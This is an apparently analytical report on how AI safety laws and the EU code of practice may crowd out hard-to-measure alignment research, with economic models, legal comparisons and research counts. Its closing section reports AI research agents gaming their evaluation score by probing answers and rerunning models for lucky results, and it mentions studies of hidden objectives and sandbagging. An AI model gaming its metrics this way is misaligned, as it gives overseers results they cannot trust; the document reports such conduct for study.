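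A developer can also take the time for required evaluations from product work. The two-task model omits this, so it probably exaggerates how much unmeasured safety work is displaced. If we add product work as a third task that competes with the other two as strongly as they compete with each other, each required unit of evaluation displaces 0.29 units of product work and 0.29 units of unmeasured safety work. The legal minimum then improves safety even if a unit of unmeasured work is worth three times as much as a unit of evaluation, because 0.29 × 3 is less than 1.

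Mandates are more hopeful if the tasks are complements, because a high enough floor on measured work then increases unmeasured work too. With a cross term of −0.4, the developer does 1.07 units of measured work without any law, so a floor of 1 has no effect. A floor of 2 raises unmeasured work from 1.43 to 1.80 and the benefit from 3.93 to 5.60.

Finally, an indifferent developer, which dislikes both tasks, has no unmeasured work to lose, so a floor of 1 raises its benefit to the public from 0 to 1. When unmeasured work is worth 3, the same floor reduces the public benefit from the conscientious developer in the table by 0.18. The combined gain of 0.82 would be misleading if the conscientious developer were also the one building the most dangerous systems.

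Companies may also differ in how narrowly they respond. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Wu of rules that regulators implement through a specific measure, such as a crash-test dummy. Organizations without strong alignment among their own people overwhelmingly optimized for the test instead of the policy's broader aim. If AI developers behave similarly, the indifferent developer's required work may be less useful than in the model, where every unit of measured work is equally useful.

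### Resentment of the minimum

The calculation so far assumes that a legal minimum doesn't change how much the developer likes doing unmeasured work. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) gives a reason to doubt this. In its experiment, a principal could set a minimum performance requirement before the agent chose what to do. Most agents performed worse when the requirement was imposed, and most of those agents said they took it as a sign of distrust.

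Even a mild reaction of this sort could cancel the gain from the floor. In the numerical example, a drop of about 9% in the developer's liking for unmeasured work would be enough. If a floor of 1 reduced the strength of that liking from 1 to 0.8, unmeasured effort would fall to 0.40 instead of 0.60, and the benefit would be 1.80, less than the 2.02 without any law.

The evidence for such a drop is mixed. Kajackaite and Werner (2015) had participants do a real task and found that a minimum requirement made no significant difference to average output, although the performance of controlled workers changed over time in some undesirable ways. An industry-wide statute is also less personal than a requirement that one person imposes on another. Anthropic publicly supported SB 53, so its managers are unlikely to take that law as an insult. Its researchers might feel differently about the paperwork,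 but these experiments did not test that.

### Competition for talented staff

A developer's staff respond to their employer's rewards as well as to the law, and competition between employers can distort those rewards. *Bonus Culture* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) models firms whose workers divide their effort between a measured task, such as sales or trading profits, and an unmeasured one, such as avoiding excessive risk. In the main version of the model, more talented workers produce more measured output with the same effort, but employers cannot see how talented each worker is.

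If employers could tell which workers were talented, they would all pay the bonus that best balances the two tasks, and competition would only raise fixed salaries. When they can't tell, a firm that offers a high salary to attract talented workers will attract everyone. A high bonus appeals more to talented workers because they produce more and so earn more from it. Competing firms therefore offer them a bonus high enough, and a salary low enough, that other workers would rather not take the offer. The talented workers then neglect the unmeasured task. Each firm would prefer weaker incentives, but the first to adopt them would lose its best workers.

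In the earlier example, the best bonus is 0.2. Suppose that a fifth of workers are talented and produce 0.5 more measured output than the others at the same effort. Competition pushes their bonus up to about 0.70, and their unmeasured effort falls from 0.86 to 0.62. A single employer with no rivals would make the opposite mistake, cutting the bonus for less talented workers to about 0.10 so that talented workers would gain less by passing as less talented. This reduces surplus by about 0.005 per worker, compared with 0.03 under competition.

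Bénabou and Tirole find that total surplus is highest at an intermediate level of competition, because some competition corrects the single employer's mistake but too much creates the opposite mistake. If the two tasks are complements, competition is always better than a single employer. If workers differ in their motivation for the unmeasured task rather than in talent, competition is either helpful or neutral. The argument against competition is therefore strongest where firms compete for workers whose talent is hard to judge.

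Bénabou and Tirole give some evidence that bonuses affect who works at a company. When the Safelite Glass Company switched from hourly wages to paying per piece, productivity rose by 44%, and about half of the increase came from changes in who joined and who left. They also quote Sandy Weill, a former chief executive of Citigroup, who told the commission investigating the 2008 financial crisis that banks copied one another's pay because they feared losing staff. Weill guessed that managing risk had become less important at many companies as a result.

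AI companies may reward shipping better models more steeply than any other measured task. If so, competition for researchers draws effort away from every kind of safety work, and a legal minimum would protect only the kind that can be documented. Bénabou and Tirole consider a different intervention, a cap on bonuses. Under perfect competition, a cap at the best level (0.2 in the example) removes the distortion completely if firms have no other way to sort workers. If firms switch to less efficient perks, such as permission to do outside consulting, the cap can make matters worse.

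### Weak floors on one firm in a chain

Safety rules can also backfire when all the work is measured. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari model a general-purpose developer that brings a technology to some level of safety and a specialist that can then raise that level. The final level determines the revenue the two firms share. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

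Suppose that revenue equals the final level of safety and that the developer and the specialist split it equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, which brings safety to 0.50, and each earns 0.1875. Now suppose the law requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49. The developer can add nothing, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference. The specialist complies because it still earns a small profit, about 0.005. The developer earns 0.245, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

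That drop is tiny, but a weaker floor does more damage. With an equal split, the developer prefers to invest only the required minimum at any floor above 0.375, so a floor of 0.38 reduces safety from 0.50 to 0.38. Below 0.375, the developer does better by investing as before. A floor of 0.50 or more cannot backfire, since it guarantees the old level of safety. Floors on both firms work better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25, more than it did without regulation. Both firms would have liked to promise this much investment, but neither could trust the other to keep the promise. The law solves that problem by requiring both to invest.

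The law in this model measures safety perfectly, so a regulator can fix this kind of backfiring by raising the legal minimum or extending it to the developer. If the law instead backfires by displacing unmeasured work, a higher minimum displaces more of it, and imposing a minimum on a second firm displaces work there too.

It is also unclear how general the backfiring result is. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of AI models that serves several competing firms, and finds that a minimum safety level for either the provider or the firms never reduces total investment in safety. Tsoy attributes the difference to modelling competition and bargaining directly and to using a more realistic cost of safety. The timing of the bargain probably also matters. In the earlier model, the two firms agree on shares of revenue before either invests, so the developer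 gains nothing by sparing the specialist some of its compliance costs. Tsoy's provider invests first and negotiates its fees afterwards, so it can charge more for a safer model. Companies that sell access to finished models look more like Tsoy's provider.

Strict floors still have drawbacks in Tsoy's model, because they reduce profits and can drive the provider out of the market or lead firms to stop using its AI. The model covers everyday failures such as toxic output or bad advice, not catastrophes. It also assumes that a regulator can design an audit that enforces the minimum without changing anyone's incentives to invest in safety. That assumption is reasonable when safety is a single quantity that improves with more training data, but it rules out displacement from the start.

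## What AI safety laws and codes ask developers to document

As of December 2026, four sets of rules set the legal minimum for the largest AI developers. Three are state laws. California's SB 53 is already in force, while New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, though the Illinois law phases in its main duties a year later. The fourth is the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers can sign this code to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The state laws mostly require developers to describe their safety work, while the EU code also sets out how they should test their models.

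| Rule | Main duties | Record that satisfies them | Who checks | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model; report serious incidents within 15 days | Framework, model reports, summaries of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same, but incidents within 72 hours | The same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
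| SB 315 (Illinois) | Much the same, with a 72-hour limit, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | The same as New York, plus a published audit report | Private auditor; state emergency agency; Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU code | Test each advanced model to a high standard, use outside evaluators, justify releasing it | Framework and a detailed report on each model | EU AI Office | Under the AI Act itself, 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

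### Disclosure duties in three states

The state laws share most of their wording. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large frontier developer as one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each large developer must publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company will get around its oversight. The law covers only catastrophic risks, meaning those in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, for example through a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's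 control.

The developer can approach these subjects more or less as it likes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill became law, notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". But the developer must then comply with its own framework, and the Attorney General can sue if it does not. Because the developer sets its own minimum, a company that runs eight evaluations of each new model breaks the law if it promised ten but not if it promised eight.

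This gives a cautious company a reason to promise only work it is sure to do and can prove it did. It could prove that it employs five alignment theorists but not how well they think, so its lawyers would probably advise against promising anything about the quality of their work. The company can also promise less later, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

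With each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. It can include these in its system card, the document about a model's abilities and risks that many companies already publish. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risk from using its models internally. Each assessment therefore takes slightly more work, because the company must also report it.

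New York's law came to resemble California's through negotiation. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on March 27, 2026. The amendment adopted California's $500 million threshold. It also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) lists third-party audits, which earlier drafts had required, among the provisions that the final law omits.

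The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the state's new oversight office consider additional reporting and publication requirements when it makes rules, a power that California's law does not grant. New York could therefore raise its minimum requirements without another statute, though the examples in the text are all further kinds of disclosure, such as information about what happened after an incident.

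Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 7, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the only one of the three laws that requires independent audits. The framework duty starts on January 1, 2028, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The audits begin on that date or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

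The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its framework and disclosure duties, explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the rules. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the developer may require the review to take place at its own offices and restrict note-taking.

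An audit covers compliance with the law, not how safe the models are, so an auditor could find that a company had followed a poor framework perfectly. Audits could either increase or reduce unmeasurable work. In the earlier example with an inaccurate inspector, the developer did extra required work to be sure of passing, and a more accurate auditor would remove the need for that. But an auditor also makes it riskier for a developer to drop a promised evaluation that is no longer informative and reassign the staff to a better idea.

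### Testing duties in the EU code

The EU code is much more specific about testing. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires developers to assess four risks from their most advanced models: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other serious risks. For each risk, they must run "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations", including "open-ended testing" for unexpected behaviour and the limits of the model's abilities.

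The code also sets standards for these tests that developers cannot meet by just reporting scores on a few familiar benchmarks. Results must be accurate within the test setting, indicate how the model behaves outside it, and be reproducible by other researchers. Developers must also try to bring out everything a model can do and reduce the chance that it deliberately underperforms.

An appendix to the code requires evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. Suitable qualifications include a PhD, recognized publications, having designed a widely used evaluation, or three years' work in a relevant field. The teams must also have enough time (the code suggests "at least 20 business days" in most cases), "adequate compute budgets" and "adequate staffing". Many people in AI safety with these qualifications could also do alignment research, so the required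 evaluations probably draw on the same scarce staff.

Outside evaluators may relieve some of the pressure on a developer's staff. Besides running its own tests, a developer must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model. The developer is exempt if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed a full assessment, or if the developer searched early and found nobody suitable. A public call open for 20 business days counts as such a search. After release, the developer must give other independent evaluators free access, including to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and normally cannot delay their findings for more than 30 business days. Outsiders then do part of the testing, but an evaluator who hires alignment researchers to do it still takes them away from other work.

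The main record is a report that the developer gives to the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees these models, by the time the developer puts a model on the market. The report must contain all relevant evaluation results, explain how the developer ran and scored each test, and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. The developer must normally update the report every six months for its most capable models. The developer must also keep detailed descriptions of its evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after the model's release.

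The report must also justify in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. Stating these conditions comes close to doing conceptual alignment research. For example, if a developer argues that its model is safe because the model never tried to sabotage its overseers in testing, someone has to consider whether a more capable model would recognize the tests, and what evidence could reveal this. The AI Office cannot verify how much thought went into the answer, but it can read the answer and object. A company that expects informed objections has some reason to employ people who can respond to them.

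### Clauses that credit general research

None of the state laws gives a developer credit for research that is not tied to its models. SB 53 does support research by providing for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to foster "research and innovation that benefits the public". The plan depends on a separate appropriation, and it would expand access to computing power but would not change what a developer gains from its own research. New York's law exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities, which reduces paperwork for theorists there but does not give companies a reason to hire theorists.

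Whistleblower rules give some protection to work that produces no document. In California and Illinois, a developer may not retaliate against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents when they report to the authorities that they reasonably believe the company is creating a catastrophic danger. These employees do not need to have written a formal assessment. The protection covers only people with those responsibilities, so a theorist who works on future models might not qualify. The rules also do not reward the long and possibly fruitless thinking that might reveal a danger.

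The EU code comes closer to rewarding general research. Its preamble says the code should encourage developers "to advance the state of the art in AI safety and security", and that alternative methods deserve recognition if a developer "can demonstrate equal or superior safety or security outcomes" more efficiently. The preamble guides how officials read the rest of the code but creates no duty. The condition on alternative methods also excludes most conceptual research, because a developer cannot demonstrate the benefits of such research when doing it.

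A separate measure requires developers to gather "model-independent information", which the code defines to include research "not tied to a specific model". Most of the methods it suggests, such as literature reviews, expert interviews and web searches, collect what other people know. A developer could count its own theorists' papers towards this duty, but it would get the same credit for reading a competitor's, so the measure rewards using conceptual research more than doing it.

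The provision on resources could cover more work that can't be measured, because it concerns a company's inputs rather than its results. The company's leadership must oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to those responsible for managing serious risks. If the company gave alignment theorists some of that responsibility, the provision would cover them even in a year when they wrote nothing. But the amount only has to be "appropriate", and the code has no benchmark for theorists comparable to the 20 business days and named qualifications for evaluators, so an official would find it much harder to show that a theory group was too small than that an evaluation was missing.

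The code also requires developers to promote a healthy risk culture. Suggested signs include staff being able to challenge decisions about risk and saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. This requirement rewards conduct that may go undocumented, although the surveys turn it into a number that a company can try to raise.

Under the same code, the minimum standard for testing rises as testing methods improve, whereas the earlier model treated the legal minimum as a fixed number. The code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, beyond what developers generally accept as best practice. If one company publishes a better way to detect a model that is hiding its abilities, others may have to adopt it. No clause similarly raises the amount of conceptual research.

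### How strong the incentives are

A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million, the threshold for counting as a large developer, and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. Repeated violations cost more. If a developer released four models in a year without the required reports, and each missing report counted as one violation in each state, it could owe up to $4 million in California and $10 million each in New York and Illinois, for a total of $24 million. That is 4.8% of the smaller company's revenue and 0.12% of the larger one's. Developers below the threshold must still publish a basic report on each frontier model, but these penalties do not apply to them.

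The Assembly committee lists ways that legislators weakened California's bill in response to opponents, including dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cutting the maximum penalty below $10 million and raising the revenue threshold above $100 million.

As in the earlier model, a penalty only has to exceed the cost of complying, so a small penalty can enforce a duty that is cheap to meet. A large developer can probably publish a framework and summarize assessments it has already done for less than $1 million. The California Legislature found that the major developers had already adopted and published such frameworks voluntarily. For those companies, the state laws mainly add paperwork and make it harder to stop publishing, so they probably displace little research. The same penalties would do little to make an unwilling company pay for an expensive testing programme,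 but the state laws do not specify one.

The EU's incentive is stronger. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows the Commission from August 2026 to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, or 25 times the maximum in the four-model example. On that timetable, the Commission had held this power for only four months by December 2026, so developers have little experience of how strictly it will use it.

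The code is voluntary, so the fine is for violating the Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing reduces a developer's administrative burden and gives it more legal certainty than proving compliance in other ways. Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. A developer that wanted to do fewer tests and more theory could decline to sign, but it would then have to persuade officials that its approach met the Act's requirements without relying on the code. The code's list of documentable work is therefore attractive even to a company that doubts the code's priorities.

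### Staff time and compliance costs

None of the four texts estimates how many hours compliance will take or what it will cost, but the EU code's figures allow a rough calculation. If a team of five spent 20 business days on each of the four named risks, a full assessment would take 400 working days, or a little under two years of one person's time. Two full assessments a year would take nearly four years of one person's time. Large developers could easily spare that time, but the burden would matter more if it fell to a few senior researchers. The true figure could be much higher, because 20 days is a suggested minimum and the calculation leaves out designing new tests, helping outside evaluators and writing the report. It could also be lower, since developers need not repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

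The state laws probably take less time. A developer covered by all three could file twelve summaries of internal-use risk a year, but it can reuse much of the same text. New York and Illinois also charge large developers a share of the cost of running the oversight system. These fees take no research time, so they are less likely to displace the work of people who are hard to replace.

The EU code may eventually produce better figures, because each model report must describe the resources the developer gave its evaluation teams. The code does not require this for researchers outside those teams, so the AI Office could see evaluation staff growing without learning whether other safety work had shrunk.

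## Which alignment work an outsider can check and which it cannot

Safety work ranges from easy to hard to measure, though the two-task model divides it into a part that a regulator can measure and a part that it can't. Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, the assessor checks only whether a metric improved, such as how often a model tells users what they want to hear. In "normal science", which includes most alignment experiments, the assessor must also judge whether the experiment was sound and what its result means, but further experiments can settle many disagreements. In conceptual research, the assessor can't rely on experiments to settle disagreements.

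Carlsmith asks whether people can judge research well enough to get good work out of AI systems. A regulator has a harder job, because it must judge from outside the company and defend its judgement if the company objects. The table ranks six kinds of safety work from easiest to hardest for a regulator to check.

| Kind of work | What an outsider can check | When | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | Whether the model scores as reported | Before or at release | Minutes for a standard test, weeks for a full assessment |
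| Jailbreak resistance | Whether attacks succeed | At release, and again as attacks improve | Days or weeks of skilled attack |
| Interpretability | Whether a claimed mechanism affects behaviour as predicted | Once the outsider can get inside the model | Weeks or months of specialist work |
| Scalable oversight | Whether a method works where someone knows the answers | After a purpose-built experiment | Thousands of dollars of computing, plus experts' time |
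| Theory of generalization | Whether proofs are valid and predictions hold in known cases | Partly now, partly when more capable models exist | Expert review, then experiments |
| Conceptual research | Whether the argument persuades other experts | Often years later | Experts' time, with no guarantee that they agree |

### What checking involves

Even when alignment work is easy to check, a quick check may miss a lot. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether safety training had damaged a model's general abilities. They used 700 questions on college subjects, school mathematics and following instructions, which take minutes to run on one processor. But the test was too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following instructions fell under all ten of the training methods they reported,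 by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, yet every method passed. An outsider who repeated the test could confirm that the methods passed but would learn little about how much they had damaged the model.

Accurate scores can also mislead. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* notes that models soon reach top scores on even difficult benchmarks, but their practical impact often lags behind their scores.

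A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but even a hundred failed attacks don't rule one out. According to Anthropic, people often find simple attacks that automated tools miss. A jailbreak matters only if the model's answer would actually help someone do harm, which may take a biologist to judge.

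Interpretability research tries to explain a model's outputs by studying its internals. If researchers think an internal feature represents deception, an outsider with access can strengthen or weaken it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In a 2025 experiment that Carlsmith uses as an example, Marks and colleagues tested whether auditing techniques could detect hidden objectives in language models. Such an experiment works because the people who planted the objective know what the auditors should find. Nobody has that knowledge of an ordinary model, so an outsider can check what a tool found but can't tell what it missed.

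Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. In one proposed method, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner. Researchers can test such methods with supervisors who lack knowledge that other people have. Carlsmith suggests giving physicists who don't know string theory an AI system that is competent in it, and seeing whether they can reproduce recent results that were not in its training data. The experiment needs someone who knows the answer, and no such person exists in the cases the method is meant for.

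A theory of generalization would predict how behaviour learned in training carries over to other situations. Bowkis and colleagues consider a developer that trains a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will then be good at designing new ones. The accuracy of the predictions is easy to check, but if the existing tests measure honesty badly, accurate predictions will not show that the new tests are any better. Some theory is mathematical, and a reader or a computer can check its proofs. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of research papers, found that about 10% presented theoretical algorithms with proofs, often without experiments. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not whether any real model satisfies them.

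Conceptual research is the hardest to check, because an official can only read it and ask experts what they think. This still provides some evidence of quality. Carlsmith observes that philosophers often agree about which work is good even when they disagree about the answers.

### Why some results resist checking

Delay is the most obvious difficulty. California requires a report with each new model and the EU code calls for updates every six months, but several generations of models may pass before anyone can test the ideas in a conceptual paper.

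A second difficulty is that nobody has the true answer to compare with the research. Checking each piece of evidence doesn't solve this, because the pieces may share a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest a new model is safe and all rely on the same theory of how models behave. If each has a 30% chance of being misleading and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about six in a million. But if all ten mislead whenever the shared theory is false, and the theory has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is at least 10%. An inspector could replicate all ten results without noticing that the theory is false.

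Much of the value of research also comes from ruling ideas out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was for years a leading proponent of "agent foundations", which tries to define concepts such as agency and optimization rigorously. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reports that the institute moved away from this work after growing pessimistic that it would yield significant results in time. If that judgement is right, it is very useful to anyone choosing what to work on next. But an inspector might struggle to tell the years spent reaching it from wasted time. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al.) notes that researchers usually publish only their successes, so failed attempts mostly go unrecorded.

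Finally, a regulator that cannot judge the work itself has to rely on experts, who may all make the same mistake. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and Bowkis and colleagues cite this belief as an example of poor collective judgement in science. An official who polled physicists in 1880 would have rated aether research highly. Physicists corrected the mistake because experiments kept contradicting them, but alignment researchers may not be able to count on experiments to expose their mistakes.

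### The view that alignment research is easy to evaluate

On a contrary view, alignment research is unusually easy to evaluate in detail. A research paper sets out its whole argument, and a competent reader can go through it line by line, whereas a homeowner can't see the wiring behind a finished wall and a company that commissions software may never read the code. Carlsmith adds that alignment researchers can observe both a model's behaviour and its internals and run experiments at the speed of a computer, which biologists and neuroscientists cannot do.

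This is a good reason to doubt that alignment researchers are especially hard for their own managers to assess. A regulator would still need readers as expert as those managers, and would have to prove those readers' opinion to a court. Reading every line also doesn't reveal objections nobody has thought of.

### What companies published, and why

Companies might do less of the research that outsiders find hard to credit. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers into eleven categories and asked how each one affected a company's reputation, its regulatory position and the usefulness of its products. The table covers six of the categories.

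| Research | Share of papers | Reputation | Regulation | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 39% | Fewer offensive answers | May prevent prohibited outputs | Much more helpful models |
| Interpretability | 24% | Attracts technical staff | Rules may demand explanations | Indirect, possibly large |
| Safety evaluations | 11% | Supports claims of safety | Increasingly required | Some lessons for improving models |
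| Safety by design | 3% | Little public attention | Hard to mandate | Unlikely soon |
| Deliberately misaligned test models | 1% | Could alarm the public | Could invite rules or liability | Little |
| Safety between AI systems | 0% | Blame is hard to assign | Hard to write rules for | Grows as agents spread |

Safety by design, the search for ways to build AI that are safer from the start, includes agent foundations, so it is probably the closest of these categories to conceptual research. Delaney and colleagues describe such high-risk foundational work as "not amenable to being mandated by regulation". But they think rules give companies a reason to develop evaluations themselves, partly to shape the tests and perhaps make them easy to pass.

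The row on misaligned test models shows that law can also discourage research with checkable results. Researchers give these models a dangerous trait, such as deceptiveness, to study it. A company that documents such a danger may find it harder to defend itself against a later negligence claim.

Counting papers is a crude method, as Delaney and colleagues acknowledge. A share of 3% is two papers. Each paper counts equally, in a single category, however much work went into it. The category for human feedback combines techniques that every chatbot company uses with speculative proposals such as debate. Companies also keep some research secret, especially on resisting attacks, where publication could help attackers. Safety between AI systems has a share of 0%, although DeepMind had published Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation among AI agents. The search missed it for reasons such as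 a title without the right keywords.

Delaney and colleagues also left the values of companies and their staff out of the analysis, because they could not tell how those values would affect the choice of research. This omission is serious here because a company's values are one of its few reasons to do unmeasured work. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its history and values may explain this better than ordinary corporate incentives.

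### Counts from 2025

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger sample of 9,439 papers on generative AI, published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The researchers, with the help of an AI model, classed 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. The companies' work in this category increasingly concentrated on aligning models and testing them before release. Only 4% of all company papers and 6% of all university papers dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and factual errors.

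*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety. Its list of active organizations adds up to 122 people at those it classes under interpretability, 100 under evaluations and 12, or 2% of the total, under agent foundations or theory. These figures are rough, drawn from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. Each organization gets only one category, so all 40 people counted at Anthropic fall under interpretability, including any theorists. Half of the evaluation staff work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, so no mandate on developers is needed to explain their jobs.

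A third count, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), sorts that year's research by topic. It lists 34 papers on capability evaluations in general, 13 on how well models act autonomously and 6 on weapons of mass destruction. Testing for help with such weapons is one of the EU code's main requirements, but Anthropic thinks this testing belongs in secured laboratories working with governments, where little of it will lead to papers. On the conceptual side, the *Shallow Review* links 24 research programmes to the difficulty of specifying human values and 6 to the difficulty of keeping AI systems willing to accept correction, though some of those programmes may be entirely experimental. The reviewers say in an accompanying post, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025), that they spent only about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of the subjects.

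### Neglect that came before the laws

The dates make it implausible that safety mandates caused the scarcity of theoretical and foundational work in all these counts. Delaney and colleagues' sample ends in July 2024, more than a year before California enacted SB 53. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the staff survey lists with ten people in agent foundations, had left that field by the end of 2024, citing pessimism about the research.

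Usefulness to the business seems to explain the mix of papers better than expected regulation does. The dates don't completely rule out regulation as an influence, because companies can respond to rules before they take effect. By 2024 the EU had adopted its AI Act, and a 2023 US executive order had told developers to share their test results with the government. But if expected regulation had been the main influence, evaluations should have made up more than 11% of the papers. The largest category was human feedback, which no law required and which made chatbots much more pleasant to use.

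Strauss and colleagues' results also support this. Many of the topics they consider neglected are fairly easy to measure. A hospital could count a model's wrong diagnoses, and a developer can see from its own records how often users catch a false statement. Strauss and colleagues think companies avoid publishing such findings because they could hurt sales or bring lawsuits, though they also blame a preoccupation with existential risk. Since companies can neglect work that outsiders could easily check, the low share of theory is weak evidence that companies neglect it because it is hard to measure.

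The small numbers still matter for judging a mandate. A company with almost no conceptual researchers has little conceptual work to lose from a strong requirement. But if only a dozen people work on theory outside the large companies, losing three of them to better-paid evaluation jobs would remove a quarter of the group. These counts don't show whether staff have moved in this way.

### AI agents as alignment researchers

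AI systems now do some of this research, and they are best at the part that is easiest to check. Carlsmith predicted in 2025 that experimental alignment research would be easier to automate than conceptual research, because experiments and formal proofs show whether an AI system has done the work well. He also gave reasons to doubt this, since conceptual work doesn't have to wait for experiments and he already found AI systems decent at philosophy.

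Two experiments published in 2026 show how far automation has come on checkable problems. Wen and colleagues asked AI agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers, which stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days for about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work.

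The result depended on a score that the agents could check as often as they liked, and they exploited it. Some changed their answer to a single question and learned the correct answer by watching whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted how the agents would cheat. When the team applied one of the best methods to Anthropic's production training, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

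Chen and colleagues set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten alignment failures that have public benchmarks, including deception and susceptibility to jailbreaks. They also gave 28 people with experience in safety research up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage, against $150 for a researcher. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

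In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours of training, the early version scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released. Cheating was less of a problem than in the earlier experiment. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly for rerunning the same model to get a lucky score. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures probably understate what agents can now do.

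Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to failures that someone can already measure. Without a benchmark for a failure, the agents have nothing to improve. Wen and colleagues accordingly expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. As testing gets easier, deciding what to measure becomes more valuable, but that decision is hard for an outsider to check.

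How far this protects unmeasured work depends on how researchers spend their time. Wen and colleagues describe a current conflict similar to the one in the multitask model: time spent on well-specified problems is unavailable for vaguer, riskier ideas that need human judgement. Agents could ease this conflict by doing some of the required work. In the earlier numerical example, a legal minimum of 1 cut unmeasured work from 0.95 to 0.60. If agents did enough of the required work to lower the cross term from 0.4 to 0.1, the same minimum would leave unmeasured work at 0.90.

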